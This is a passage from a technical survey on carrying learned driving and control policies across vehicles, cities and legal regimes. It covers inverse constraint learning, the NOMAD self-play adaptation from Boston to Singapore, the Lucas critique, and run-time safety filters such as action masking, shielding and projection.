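Here d_U is the number of independent components of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations halves the bound. This rate assumes that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds. The number of available dynamics affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate. For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that term.

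Villin and colleagues tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations and could choose among ten sets of dynamics. These sets all differed from one another to a similar degree in the "even" collections, while some were much more alike than others in the "uneven" ones. The table gives the largest shortfall over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, multiplied by 100.

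| Method | Even collection | Uneven collection |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one set | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied under one set | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned under a single set of dynamics transferred worse than a copied policy, so the supposed advantage of rewards depended on varied demonstrations. Actively choosing the dynamics helped most in the uneven collections. In another test with 100 mazes, active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that all the reachable cells were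 worth the same.

The version without a warm-up did best, but the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the method has so far worked only in small environments with a finite number of states. A more basic assumption, that the expert has the same reward everywhere, matters for moves between legal regimes. An engineer can pool demonstrations from icy and dry roads, but can pool those from Albany and Manhattan, where traffic rules differ, only if location is one of the reward's features.

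Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to proceed when no further demonstrations are available. Picking any reward that fits the existing demonstrations often fails in new environments, and planning for the worst reward that fits can be too cautious. They prefer to plan for an average of the rewards that fit, and they derive a formula for it. The average makes it possible to act despite the ambiguity, but it does not identify which reward the expert had.

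### Inverse constraint learning

Often the goal is known and only the prohibition has to be inferred. If a driver wants to reach the destination quickly but takes a detour, something must rule out the direct route. Inverse constraint learning searches for a constraint that explains why an expert gave up reward. It uses the constrained MDP described earlier, with a known reward and an unknown cost.

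*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats the problem as a game between two players, one choosing a policy and the other a constraint. Suppose the demonstrations show people driving through a forest. The game starts with no constraint and repeats two steps:

1. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward that respects the current constraint. In the first round, it drives straight through the trees.
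2. The constraint player looks for the cost function that best separates the policies found so far from the experts:

ĉ = the cost c that maximises the average of J_c(π) − J_c(π_E)

Here J_c is expected total cost, π is a policy from step 1, and π_E is the expert's policy. In practice, the constraint player trains a classifier to give high scores to states that the learned policies visit and low scores to states that the experts visit. The trees then get a high cost, so the next policy has to go around them.

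Demonstrations of several tasks produce a tighter constraint, because people driving between many different points cover more of the permitted area. With few tasks, the classifier can wrongly treat a place as forbidden because nobody needed to go there.

A simpler alternative is to learn a correction to the known reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this needs less data but transfers less safely. Suppose a forbidden shortcut saves time worth 3 in reward and the learned correction subtracts 4. In a city where the same shortcut saves time worth 10, the policy will take it. A separate cost with a limit of zero forbids the shortcut however much time it saves. Yue and colleagues describe the transfer of learned constraints to new environments as largely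 unexplored.

### What the learned constraint contains

If the people driving through the forest never hit a tree, one might expect inverse constraint learning to recover the positions of the trees. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that it generally recovers something larger. They distinguish two sets of states:

- The failure set contains the states in which the constraint is already broken, such as a car touching a tree.
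- The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which the car can no longer be sure of avoiding this, whatever the driver does. A car one metre from a tree at high speed is in the tube but not in the failure set.

The failure set depends on where the trees are. The tube also depends on how well the car brakes and steers, and on disturbances such as wind.

In the first of the proof's two parts, Qadri and colleagues show that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to a collision. A driver who stays out of the tube never hits a tree, because the tube includes the failure set. The best policies under the two prohibitions are therefore the same.

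They then work out what the classifier learns in the first round of the game. The unconstrained policy receives a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert has the same bonus and visits every state outside the tube, but none inside it. If ρ is how often a policy visits a state, the ideal classifier gives each state the score

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

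The score is infinite inside the backward reachable tube, where the denominator is zero, and finite everywhere else.

This assumes a perfect solver and an expert who visits every safe state. Real experts don't, but demonstrations of many tasks can together cover the space.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. They trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran five rounds of the game for each version. They also calculated the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states.

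The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from each car resembled that car's tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may be why researchers believed the method recovered the failure set. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. The experiment covers one simple system, but the argument about indistinguishable demonstrations does not depend on it.

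### Moving a learned constraint to another vehicle

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and a loaded truck that brakes at 4 m/s² are both travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle they cannot steer around. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so the car needs 25 m and the truck needs 50 m. A constraint learned from ideal demonstrations forbids being closer to the obstacle than 25 m at this speed if the car gave the demonstrations, and 50 m if the truck did. The table shows what happens at 30 m.

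| Constraint learned from | Vehicle that uses it | 30 m at 20 m/s | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | Allowed | It can stop with 5 m to spare |
| Car | Truck | Allowed | It hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s even under full braking |
| Truck | Truck | Forbidden | It has to start braking earlier, as it should |
| Truck | Car | Forbidden | It keeps twice the distance it needs |

Using the car's constraint to check the truck's state at each moment is dangerous. An engineer can avoid this danger by training a new policy for the truck, in an accurate simulator, to stay out of the car's forbidden states. A truck that brakes too late will enter those states before it reaches the obstacle, so the policy learns to start braking at 50 m.

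Qadri and colleagues expect a sluggish vehicle trained this way to be too cautious unless the source vehicle was perfectly agile. This does not happen in the braking example, because the car's forbidden set lies inside the truck's tube. Any truck policy that can always avoid the obstacle therefore already stays out of that set. Training does not help in the other direction, because a car trained under the truck's constraint still has to keep 50 m away.

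State-by-state checks are common in safety filters, which correct a controller's commands when they would lead to danger. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trained filters on those labels. In their simulations, a drone with such a filter crashed in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% for a filter trained on correct labels. Three simpler systems collided in 0 to 1.8% of runs. Each filter ran on the system its demonstrations came from, so these figures do not include any loss from transfer.

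As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. This intersection should approximate the failure set. An engineer could then calculate the tube for a new vehicle from that set and the vehicle's dynamics. They offer this as future work and have not tested it.

The braking example suggests a limit to the idea. Combining the car's and the truck's constraints forbids distances under 25 m at 20 m/s, the same as the car's constraint alone. Adding a vehicle that brakes at 16 m/s² reduces this to 12.5 m. If the vehicles differ only in braking, the intersection is never closer to the failure set than the tube of the vehicle that brakes hardest. The intersection is also sensitive to errors, because a dangerous state becomes allowed if any one of the learned constraints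 misses it.

Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the classifier received the distance to the obstacle but not the speed, it could not learn a stopping distance. A car moving at 1 m/s can safely come within about 6 cm, so the demonstrations would include nearly every distance, and the classifier would learn to forbid only contact. But the engineer has to know in advance which features to leave out.

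Other recent work reduces the data needed to learn constraints within a single system. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) chooses informative starting points and goals for new demonstrations, but does not vary the dynamics. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations and uses it to generate better-rewarded actions that the expert did not take, which avoids the need to collect examples of unsafe behaviour. It also analyses how errors in the learned dynamics distort the constraint.

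### Learning rules as logical formulas

A set of forbidden states can't express a rule about order, such as waiting until a light turns green. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn rules of this kind as temporal-logic formulas. Their method keeps the game between two players but replaces the classifier with a genetic algorithm:

1. The program generates many candidate formulas, including simple ones such as "always A" and "A until B".
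2. It adjusts the thresholds in each formula and scores it by the share of the learned policies' runs that violate it. A formula that any demonstration violates scores zero. Long formulas lose points.
3. It combines and alters the best formulas, and repeats.
4. It trains a policy to maximise reward while satisfying the best formula, using a Lagrange multiplier and the robustness value. It then returns to step 1 with the new policy's runs.

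In one navigation task, the true rule was to always stay more than 0.2 units from red regions, and to stay more than 0.25 units from blue regions until coming within 0.08 units of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the program found a similar formula with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. The other tasks were visiting three regions in order, wiping a surface with enough pressure between two points, and inserting a peg into a shallow hole while keeping it in contact.

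Cho, Jang and Park then used the learned formulas to train new policies in new environments, including larger maps, wavy surfaces, and holes tilted by 45° or 90°, compared with at most 10° in the demonstrations. Their method had the lowest violation rates of the six they compared. The others violated the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one method in the wiping task, but that method often got stuck at the start.

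Cho, Jang and Park's method still violated the true rule in 63.3% of runs in the new peg tasks, although mostly by small amounts. Many of these violations seem to come from policies that did not obey the learned formula. Among runs that satisfied an example formula learned for the peg task, 11.2% violated the true rule. The figures for the three other tasks were 0%, 1.3% and 18.5%. Cho, Jang and Park also used the peg formula on a real robot arm, which inserted the peg into holes at three new angles after four hours of further training for each angle.

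A lawyer or engineer can read a learned formula and correct a threshold, which is much harder with a neural network. But the formula still comes from safe demonstrations under particular dynamics. If every demonstrator drove a car with good brakes, a threshold for following distance could reflect that car's stopping distance, just as a learned set of states would. The tests changed the maps, surfaces and angles but not the robot's abilities, so they do not show how well the formulas would transfer to a different robot.

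### Custom and law

All these methods assume that the demonstrators follow the rule the engineer wants. Recordings of ordinary people show custom as well as law, including violations that have become routine. Suppose the speed limit on a street is 50 km/h, drivers often reach 58, and the operator of a delivery fleet wants its cars to stay below 40 because of a school. The recordings would suggest a limit of about 58, which is neither the legal limit nor the operator's.

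The ideal version of inverse constraint learning is especially sensitive to violations. In Qadri and colleagues' proof, a state is forbidden only if the expert never visits it, so a single visit makes it permitted. The formula search has a similar weakness. If 99 drivers stop at a stop sign and one rolls through, "always stop" scores zero, and the program has to find a formula that accepts all 100.

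Practical classifiers use a threshold, so they can still forbid behaviour that demonstrators occasionally show. If an unconstrained policy speeds 100 times as often as the demonstrators do, the ideal score for speeding is log 100, or about 4.6. This score is finite, but an engineer could set the threshold below it and treat speeding as forbidden. The threshold determines how common a violation has to be before the system treats it as accepted practice. Qadri and colleagues chose their threshold for demonstrators who never broke the rule, so their choice doesn't show what threshold to use for recordings of real traffic.

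Inferred rules can also be stricter than the law. Yang and Sibai point out that if an expert avoids safe states for reasons that the known reward does not explain, the method learns that those states are forbidden. For example, if drivers habitually wait at red lights where they may legally turn right, the method would infer that the turn is banned.

More data won't correct either kind of error if the habit is widespread. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to imperfect experts by adding an error term proportional to how far the experts fall short of optimal. But a driver who speeds on purpose may be acting optimally for a reward that puts little weight on the speed limit. Inverse reinforcement learning would then recover the driver's reward correctly, and a policy trained on it would speed in the next city too.

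Where a written rule exists, an engineer can express it as a formula, check the recordings against it, and remove or label the violations before learning from the rest. This would keep the 58 km/h drivers from determining the inferred speed limit. It would not help with inferring how large a gap to leave when merging, because there is no written rule for identifying drivers who cut in too close.

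## Retraining for a new place, where other people also behave differently

When developers take a driving policy to a new city, they usually record how people drive there and train the policy further on the recordings, which include local habits, some of them illegal. Wang and colleagues call this approach slow and expensive, citing Waymo's test drives in Tokyo with human drivers. Their method, NOMAD ("no data map-based self-play for autonomous driving"), adapts a policy without recordings of how people drive in the target city. In the main test, they moved a policy from Boston, where traffic keeps right, to Singapore, where it keeps left.

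### Building the target city in a simulator

NOMAD has three stages:

1. Behaviour cloning in the source city. A network learns to copy recorded Boston drivers from 3,200 scenes of nine seconds each. Ten times a second, it receives the car's speed and goal, the nearby vehicles and the nearby road, and outputs a small change in position and heading.
2. A simulator of the target city. For each of 3,200 pieces of the Singapore map, a program generates eight traffic scenes. It draws the number of vehicles from a rough estimate of the city's traffic density, places them in lanes facing the direction of traffic, and gives them speeds that average 85% of the local limit. Each moving vehicle's goal is further along the lanes, typically about nine seconds away.
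3. Self-play. Copies of the Boston policy control all the moving vehicles and keep learning for a billion steps. A vehicle earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

The maps did not include speed limits, so Wang and colleagues used the highest starting speed recorded on each piece of road. They also estimated traffic density from recordings. The simulator therefore used some local traffic data, although road signs and traffic sensors could supply this information elsewhere.

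### What the KL term preserves

With so simple a reward, a policy can learn to reach its goals while speeding up, slowing down and turning in ways that people do not. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise it for drifting away from the Boston policy, π₀, which stays frozen:

maximise over π: J(π) − λ · E[ average over steps of D(π₀ ‖ π) ]

J is the usual PPO objective for the reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.08 in the main experiments). D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For an observation o, it is

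D(π₀ ‖ π) = Σₐ π₀(a | o) · log( π₀(a | o) / π(a | o) )

The sum weights each action by how often the Boston policy takes it. In this invented example, two new policies differ from the Boston policy in different ways.

| Action | Boston policy | New policy A | New policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Keep speed | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Move left | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Divergence from the Boston policy | 0 | 1.13 | 0.31 |

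Policy A has almost stopped taking an action that was common in Boston, while policy B has started taking one that was rare there. A's penalty is more than three times B's. If π₀ and π were swapped in the formula, B's penalty would be larger, at 0.78 compared with 0.44 for A. The version that Wang and colleagues chose preserves the range of ordinary Boston driving while allowing manoeuvres that Singapore's roads require.

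The KL term doesn't distinguish good driving from local custom, so it preserves smooth braking but also how Boston drivers merge and how much space they leave. A larger λ made the adapted policies more realistic but less likely to reach their goals, and a smaller λ had the opposite effect.

### Results in Singapore and Boston

Wang and colleagues tested the policies in 800 recorded Singapore scenes. A car succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds. A realism score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the policy's speeds, accelerations, gaps and road positions match those of the recorded drivers. Training produces many versions of the policy. The table gives the range for those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other version is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

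| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19% | 0.61 |
| Boston policy, unchanged | 42% | 0.68 |
| Policy cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded drivers' own actions, rounded to the nearest available action | 88% | 0.81 |

Some of NOMAD's gain comes from better driving in general rather than from adapting to Singapore. The Boston policy succeeded in only 56% of scenes in Boston, so reinforcement learning would probably have improved it anywhere. The policy cloned from local drivers is also a weak baseline, because cloning generally needs far more than 3,200 scenes to work well.

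The next table shows the percentage of scenes that ended in each kind of failure, in both directions of transfer.

| Failure | Boston to Singapore, unchanged | Boston to Singapore, NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, unchanged | Singapore to Boston, NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Hit another vehicle | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Did both | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
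| Only ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

In Singapore, most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. In one Boston scene, cars running the unchanged Singapore policy kept left, and two collided head-on after 3.6 seconds. With NOMAD, the cars in the same scene kept right and all reached their goals.

The reward has no term for driving on the correct side of the road. That rule comes indirectly from the map. The generated vehicles start in lanes that point the right way, with goals further along those lanes, so a car on the wrong side meets oncoming traffic.

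### Removing the prior, the map and the driving side

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the Boston policy, training the cars from scratch by self-play on the Singapore map. Success rose to about 99%, but realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70. The cars therefore did not need to copy human drivers first to reach their goals, but doing so helped them drive like people.

They also kept the Boston policy but ran the self-play in Boston instead of on the Singapore map. The resulting policies did better in Singapore than the unchanged Boston policy but remained well below NOMAD. That gap is the best evidence that the Singapore map itself contributed, since these policies had as much self-play as NOMAD.

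Most of the difficulty of moving from Boston to Singapore seems to come from road shapes, junction layouts and traffic patterns, rather than from the switch to driving on the left. When Wang and colleagues flipped the Singapore map so that its traffic kept right, the unchanged Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. NOMAD also produced similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, both of which have right-hand traffic.

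### What the map leaves out

Neither measure covers the traffic code. A car that ran a red light and reached its goal would count as a success, and none of the nine components of the realism score concerns signals or right of way. The reward omits these rules too. An engineer would have to add penalties for breaking them, as the Tartu project did for red lights, or supply the local traffic code as an input while the policy is running.

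The higher realism score is also weak evidence that the cars learned Singapore's driving habits, since the gain came mainly from staying on the road. During training, the component for position on the road rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87. The component for interactions with other vehicles hardly changed, and the one for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42.

The NOMAD cars had little practice at negotiating with other traffic. The generated scenes typically contained four vehicles, and a vehicle's nearest neighbour was about 124 metres away, compared with 27 metres in the recorded scenes. In the main tests, every moving vehicle ran the same policy. When Wang and colleagues instead replayed the recorded drivers around a single NOMAD car, its success rate fell, although it still did much better than the unchanged policy. Differences in driving customs don't explain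 all of that fall, because a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever happens in front of it.

Wang and colleagues trained five NOMAD policies independently and mixed them in traffic to check whether each training run had produced its own conventions. The mixed groups did as well as groups running a single policy, which the researchers attribute to the shared Boston policy and the KL term. But five policies that all started from the Boston policy could share conventions that drivers in Singapore do not follow. Wang and colleagues themselves list local driving culture among the things that a map does not capture.

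### The Lucas critique

A full set of recordings from Singapore would show how people drive under the current rules and among the current drivers, but they might drive differently if either changed. The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in a 1976 paper about the models governments used to choose economic policies.

Those models implied that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation. But workers demand wages and firms set prices based on the inflation they expect. If a government keeps inflation high for years, people come to expect it and raise their wages and prices to match, so the gain in employment may not last. More generally, a relation estimated under one policy regime may not hold under another, because it depends on decisions that people made with the old regime in mind. This is now called the Lucas critique. *Rational Expectations and Policy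 Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes the mistake as changing the policy rule in a model without letting people's expectations respond.

If people adjust to the policy in use, the dynamics T, which include their behaviour, depend on that policy. An engineer who tests a new policy π′ on data recorded under an old policy π is estimating

G(π′, T_π), whereas deployment will produce G(π′, T_π′)

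The two returns can differ even if the data are perfect and unlimited.

Suppose a delivery van passes ten crossings on each trip, with one person waiting at each. Drivers in this city rarely stop, so only one person in ten steps into the road. A company designs a van that stops for anyone who steps out, and each stop takes ten seconds. In a test using recorded pedestrian behavior, the van loses ten seconds per trip. Once people learn that these vans always stop, nine in ten might step out, and the van would lose 90 seconds per trip. A trial with one van would probably miss this, because few pedestrians would have met it before. A large fleet, or a law that made every driver stop, would change what people expect.

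The critique establishes that behaviour can shift, but the shift may be small. Keynesian economists later tested whether policy changes had altered behaviour in this way, and they generally attributed the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s to other causes. Anyone moving a reinforcement learning policy also has to measure the size of the response.

Modellers can let the simulated people learn as well. *ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a general two-layer framework for this. In a policy design problem, one layer adjusts the rule, such as a tax, and the other contains simulated people who adapt their behaviour to it. The modeller no longer has to assume that behaviour is fixed, but still has to assume what people want. If that assumption is wrong, the simulated taxpayers will not adapt as real ones would.

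### Transfer across two tax regimes

Old data remain useful after a change of rules if the relation being learned keeps the same form. *Transfer Learning Across Policy Regimes in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Garrone, 2026) tested this in simulations of emissions regulation. One learner started from scratch under the new regime and considered many possible relations between the tax and total emissions. The other carried over structural knowledge from the old regime and so considered fewer.

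The transferred knowledge improved predictions from small samples when the new relation was still a straight line, but made them worse when the new regime introduced a threshold. With the threshold, the errors persisted as more data came in.

Suppose that emissions under the old regime were 100 minus twice the tax. If the new relation is 80 minus the tax, both numbers have changed, but a learner that assumes a straight line can find them from two exact observations. Now suppose that firms ignore any tax below 20 but all buy cleaner equipment once it reaches 20, so that emissions drop from 100 to 50. A straight line fitted to taxes spread evenly between 0 and 40 will pass through 75 at the threshold, so it will be wrong by 25 just on either side, no matter how many observations the learner collects.

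The experiments were deliberately simple, and their designer knew which regime had the threshold. Regulators and engineers usually don't know this, but they can compare early data from the new regime with the old model's predictions, and drop the old model's assumptions if the errors stay large as the data accumulate.

### A pedestrian in traffic that yields

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* shows how a change in drivers' habits can alter a pedestrian's behaviour even when the pedestrian's goals stay the same. The pedestrian is a policy trained to cross roads in the CARLA simulator. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back, using noisy estimates of how the nearest cars are moving. It receives a reward of 40 for reaching the other side and a penalty of 120 if a car hits it, with smaller penalties for time, near misses, running and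 stepping back.

During training, the cars stopped for traffic lights and congestion but did not give way to pedestrians. The first test changed only the map and kept traffic broadly similar.

| Setting | Crossed | Did not cross in time | Hit by a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, unchanged policy | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

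The unchanged policy's rate of successful crossings was almost the same on the new map, but collisions rose by about a quarter. Further training recovered part of the loss.

The second test moved the pedestrian into the sparser, slower and more yielding traffic described earlier. Under the unchanged policy, the pedestrian was rarely hit. With further training, it hesitated less, abandoned fewer crossings, ran or stepped back less often, and mostly just walked across. The rewards for safety, speed and effort had not changed, so the new behaviour was a response to the new traffic.

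Differences in pedestrian behaviour matter for testing cars. If a driving policy were trained around pedestrians who hesitate at the kerb and often retreat, the car would have time to react. In a place where drivers usually yield, the same policy would have to handle pedestrians who walk straight out.

The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from yielding, because traffic density and speed changed at the same time. It also did not compare the retrained pedestrian with people in a city where drivers yield. The results support the direction of the effect, but an engineer could not use them to predict how people in a particular city will cross.

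### Traffic unlike the training partners

The behavior of other drivers also varies, and a policy trained by self-play may depend on it more than the policy's scores indicate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark that measures this by placing one policy among several kinds of simulated traffic in the same recorded scenes. The figures below are for a policy trained by self-play with PPO and tested in 1,000 scenes chosen because they require a lot of interaction, such as merges and turns across traffic.

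| Other vehicles | Collisions caused by the policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cars trained by the same self-play | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Rule-based cars that follow their lane | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART, a model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Aggressive learned drivers | 3.6% | 79.3% |
| Normal learned drivers | 5.0% | 73.7% |
| Cautious learned drivers | 5.1% | 69.6% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

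The policy caused at least seven times as many collisions in every unfamiliar kind of traffic as in familiar traffic. The figure for replayed drivers overstates the danger, because a real driver would often have braked. A cautious rule-based planner caused collisions in only 3.1% of the scenes with replayed drivers, but it reached its goal in only 21.2% of them.

Cautious traffic was harder for the policy than aggressive traffic. Cars that wait for everyone else can block the road, and a policy that has learned to expect them to move may not get past them. An operator therefore can't assume that a policy will do well in a city just because its drivers are more polite.

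Distelzweig and colleagues continued training for 100 billion steps, but this did not solve the problem. Collisions among cars trained together stayed close to zero, while the collision rate with rule-based cars remained about ten times as high and did not decline steadily. They consider varying the drivers' reward weights during training, as Gigaflow did, to be effective, though it needs enormous amounts of simulated driving.

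They also tried a less demanding remedy that combines the learned policy with the rule-based planner. The planner drives whenever it finds an acceptable path. If it finds none, the program takes the learned policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for a second and picks the best. This reduced collisions to 0.8% against the rule-based cars and 11.5% against replayed drivers, although the share of goals reached against the rule-based cars fell slightly, to 76.7%.

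BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, and its scenes come from recordings made in American cities. Its cautious and aggressive drivers are settings of one learned policy, not models of drivers in particular countries. The results show that a policy can be sensitive to other drivers' behaviour, but not how well it would drive in Singapore.

### When self-play can replace observation

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain that a policy trained only against itself can safely face unfamiliar opponents in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go. If self-play settles on a stable solution in such a game, no opponent can exploit it, even one with a completely different style.

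Driving is different because drivers usually gain by coordinating, and more than one way of coordinating may work. Suppose that drivers in one city flash their headlights to give way at a narrow bridge, and drivers in another flash them to claim it. Either convention works if everyone follows it. But when drivers from the two cities meet at a bridge, they interpret a flash in opposite ways and may both wait or both go. Self-play could settle on either convention and earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the reward which one the target city uses.

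Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten simulated cars to drive on a grid. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Cars did well in their own group but worse in a group with the other convention.

Their remedy adds a few observations from the place where the car will be used. If D is a set of observed situations and the actions people took in them, training maximises

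expected return + λ · Σ log π(a | s), summed over the pairs (s, a) in D

Twenty observations, two for each car, were enough to lead self-play to the right side of the road, though far too few to learn to drive by copying. The cars learned to reach goals and avoid collisions through self-play, so the observations were needed only to select between two conventions. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as widening the range of starting points from which self-play reaches the convention in use.

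NOMAD's KL term also adds imitation to self-play, but the policy imitates driving in the source city, Boston. This did little harm when the policy had to switch sides of the road, because the lanes and goals on the Singapore map outweighed it. For a convention that the map doesn't show, such as the meaning of flashing headlights, nothing would shift the policy from Boston's version. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with both self-play and Singapore recordings, and it did only modestly better than NOMAD. But all the cars in that comparison ran the same policy, so the success rate could hardly have shown the benefit of knowing what local drivers expect.

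Self-play may also miss a convention that benefits an agent only once others follow it. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, two agents could collect plants alone for a reward of 1 per plant, or reach a stag at the same moment for a reward of 5 each. Agents trained together in the ordinary way never learned to hunt the stag. They often learned to when they were also given a moderate number of observations of agents that did. Taking turns where two lanes merge could be similar, because a driver who leaves a gap gains little if nobody else does.

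Self-play in the target setting can therefore replace observing people when the map and the physics largely determine the right behaviour, as with staying on a narrow road. When several conventions would work equally well, a few local observations may be enough to choose between them, if people there have settled on one. Self-play cannot teach a policy a written law that is missing from the simulator, and it gives misleading results when the simulated people have different goals from the real ones. For example, simulated cars rewarded only for reaching their goals and avoiding collisions will not reproduce the behaviour of an impatient driver or a nervous pedestrian.

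Sometimes an engineer can't observe how people behave under a new rule because it hasn't taken effect yet. Before a city bans turns on red, for example, every recording shows pedestrians who expect cars to turn. The engineer can add the ban to the simulator and let both the simulated drivers and pedestrians learn again, which at least allows their behaviour to change. The resulting prediction depends on the rewards the engineer gave them, and it can't be tested against real behaviour until the first weeks after the ban.

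## Supplying the rules when the policy is used

A new rule may take effect before a policy can be retrained. Reward conditioning and adjustable cost limits let an operator change how strictly a trained policy follows a rule, but only if the rule was part of training. Engineers can instead keep local rules outside the trained weights, either by checking each action against the rules before the equipment carries it out or by giving a language model the text of the rules and a description of the situation.

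### Masking, shielding and projection

A run-time filter needs a test φ(s, a) that equals 1 if a program has verified that action a is allowed in state s, and 0 otherwise. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort filters by what they do with the result:

- Action masking lets the policy choose only among the allowed actions.
- Action replacement, often called shielding, lets the policy propose anything. If the proposal fails the test, the program substitutes an allowed action, either at random or from a fallback controller.
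- Action projection substitutes the allowed action that is closest to the proposal.

If the policy chooses from a finite list, an engineer can mask it by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescaling the rest:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · φ(s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · φ(s, b)

Suppose a car is trained where drivers must leave cyclists a gap of 1 metre, then moved to a place that requires 1.5 metres. It is behind a cyclist in a narrow lane, and a truck is approaching. Passing the cyclist at 1.2 metres would leave 50 centimetres between the car and the truck, while passing at 1.5 metres would leave 20 centimetres. The fallback is to stay behind the cyclist. The table shows how often the car would take each action under each kind of filter.

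| Action | Policy alone | Masking | Replacement at random | Replacement by fallback | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1.2 m | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pass at 1.5 m | 1% | 3% | 36% | 1% | 71% |
| Stay behind | 29% | 97% | 64% | 99% | 29% |

Projection usually sends the car through the 20-centimetre gap, because moving over by 30 centimetres is a smaller change than dropping back. This is legal, but the policy almost always avoided it, and for good reason. Masking, by contrast, keeps the policy's preferences among the legal options.

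Krasowski and colleagues compared the filters on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All of them prevented every violation, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Training also went better when the policy received a penalty each time the filter intervened. The goal in both tasks is to stay stable, so safe actions tend to be useful ones, and the ranking may not hold for a vehicle that has to reach a destination.

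### A filter for the collision rules at sea

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff trained a ship with a mask built from the formal collision rules described earlier. The policy chooses among combinations of seven accelerations and seven rates of turn. At each step, a program works out which rule applies and shortens the list accordingly:

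- If no rule applies, every ordinary action stays on the list.
- If the ship must stand on, the only action left is to keep course and speed.
- If the ship must give way, the program simulates each turn that makes the required change of course within 40 seconds. It extends the manoeuvre, up to 200 seconds, until the ships are no longer on a collision course, and it keeps only the turns that lead to such a manoeuvre.
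- If the other ship could reach this ship's path within three minutes, an emergency controller takes over.

They prove that every action left on the list complies with the formal rules. The proof assumes two motor vessels on the open sea, no obstacles, and exact knowledge of the other ship's position and movement. They do not prove that the emergency manoeuvre minimises the risk of collision, because the COLREGs do not define what that means.

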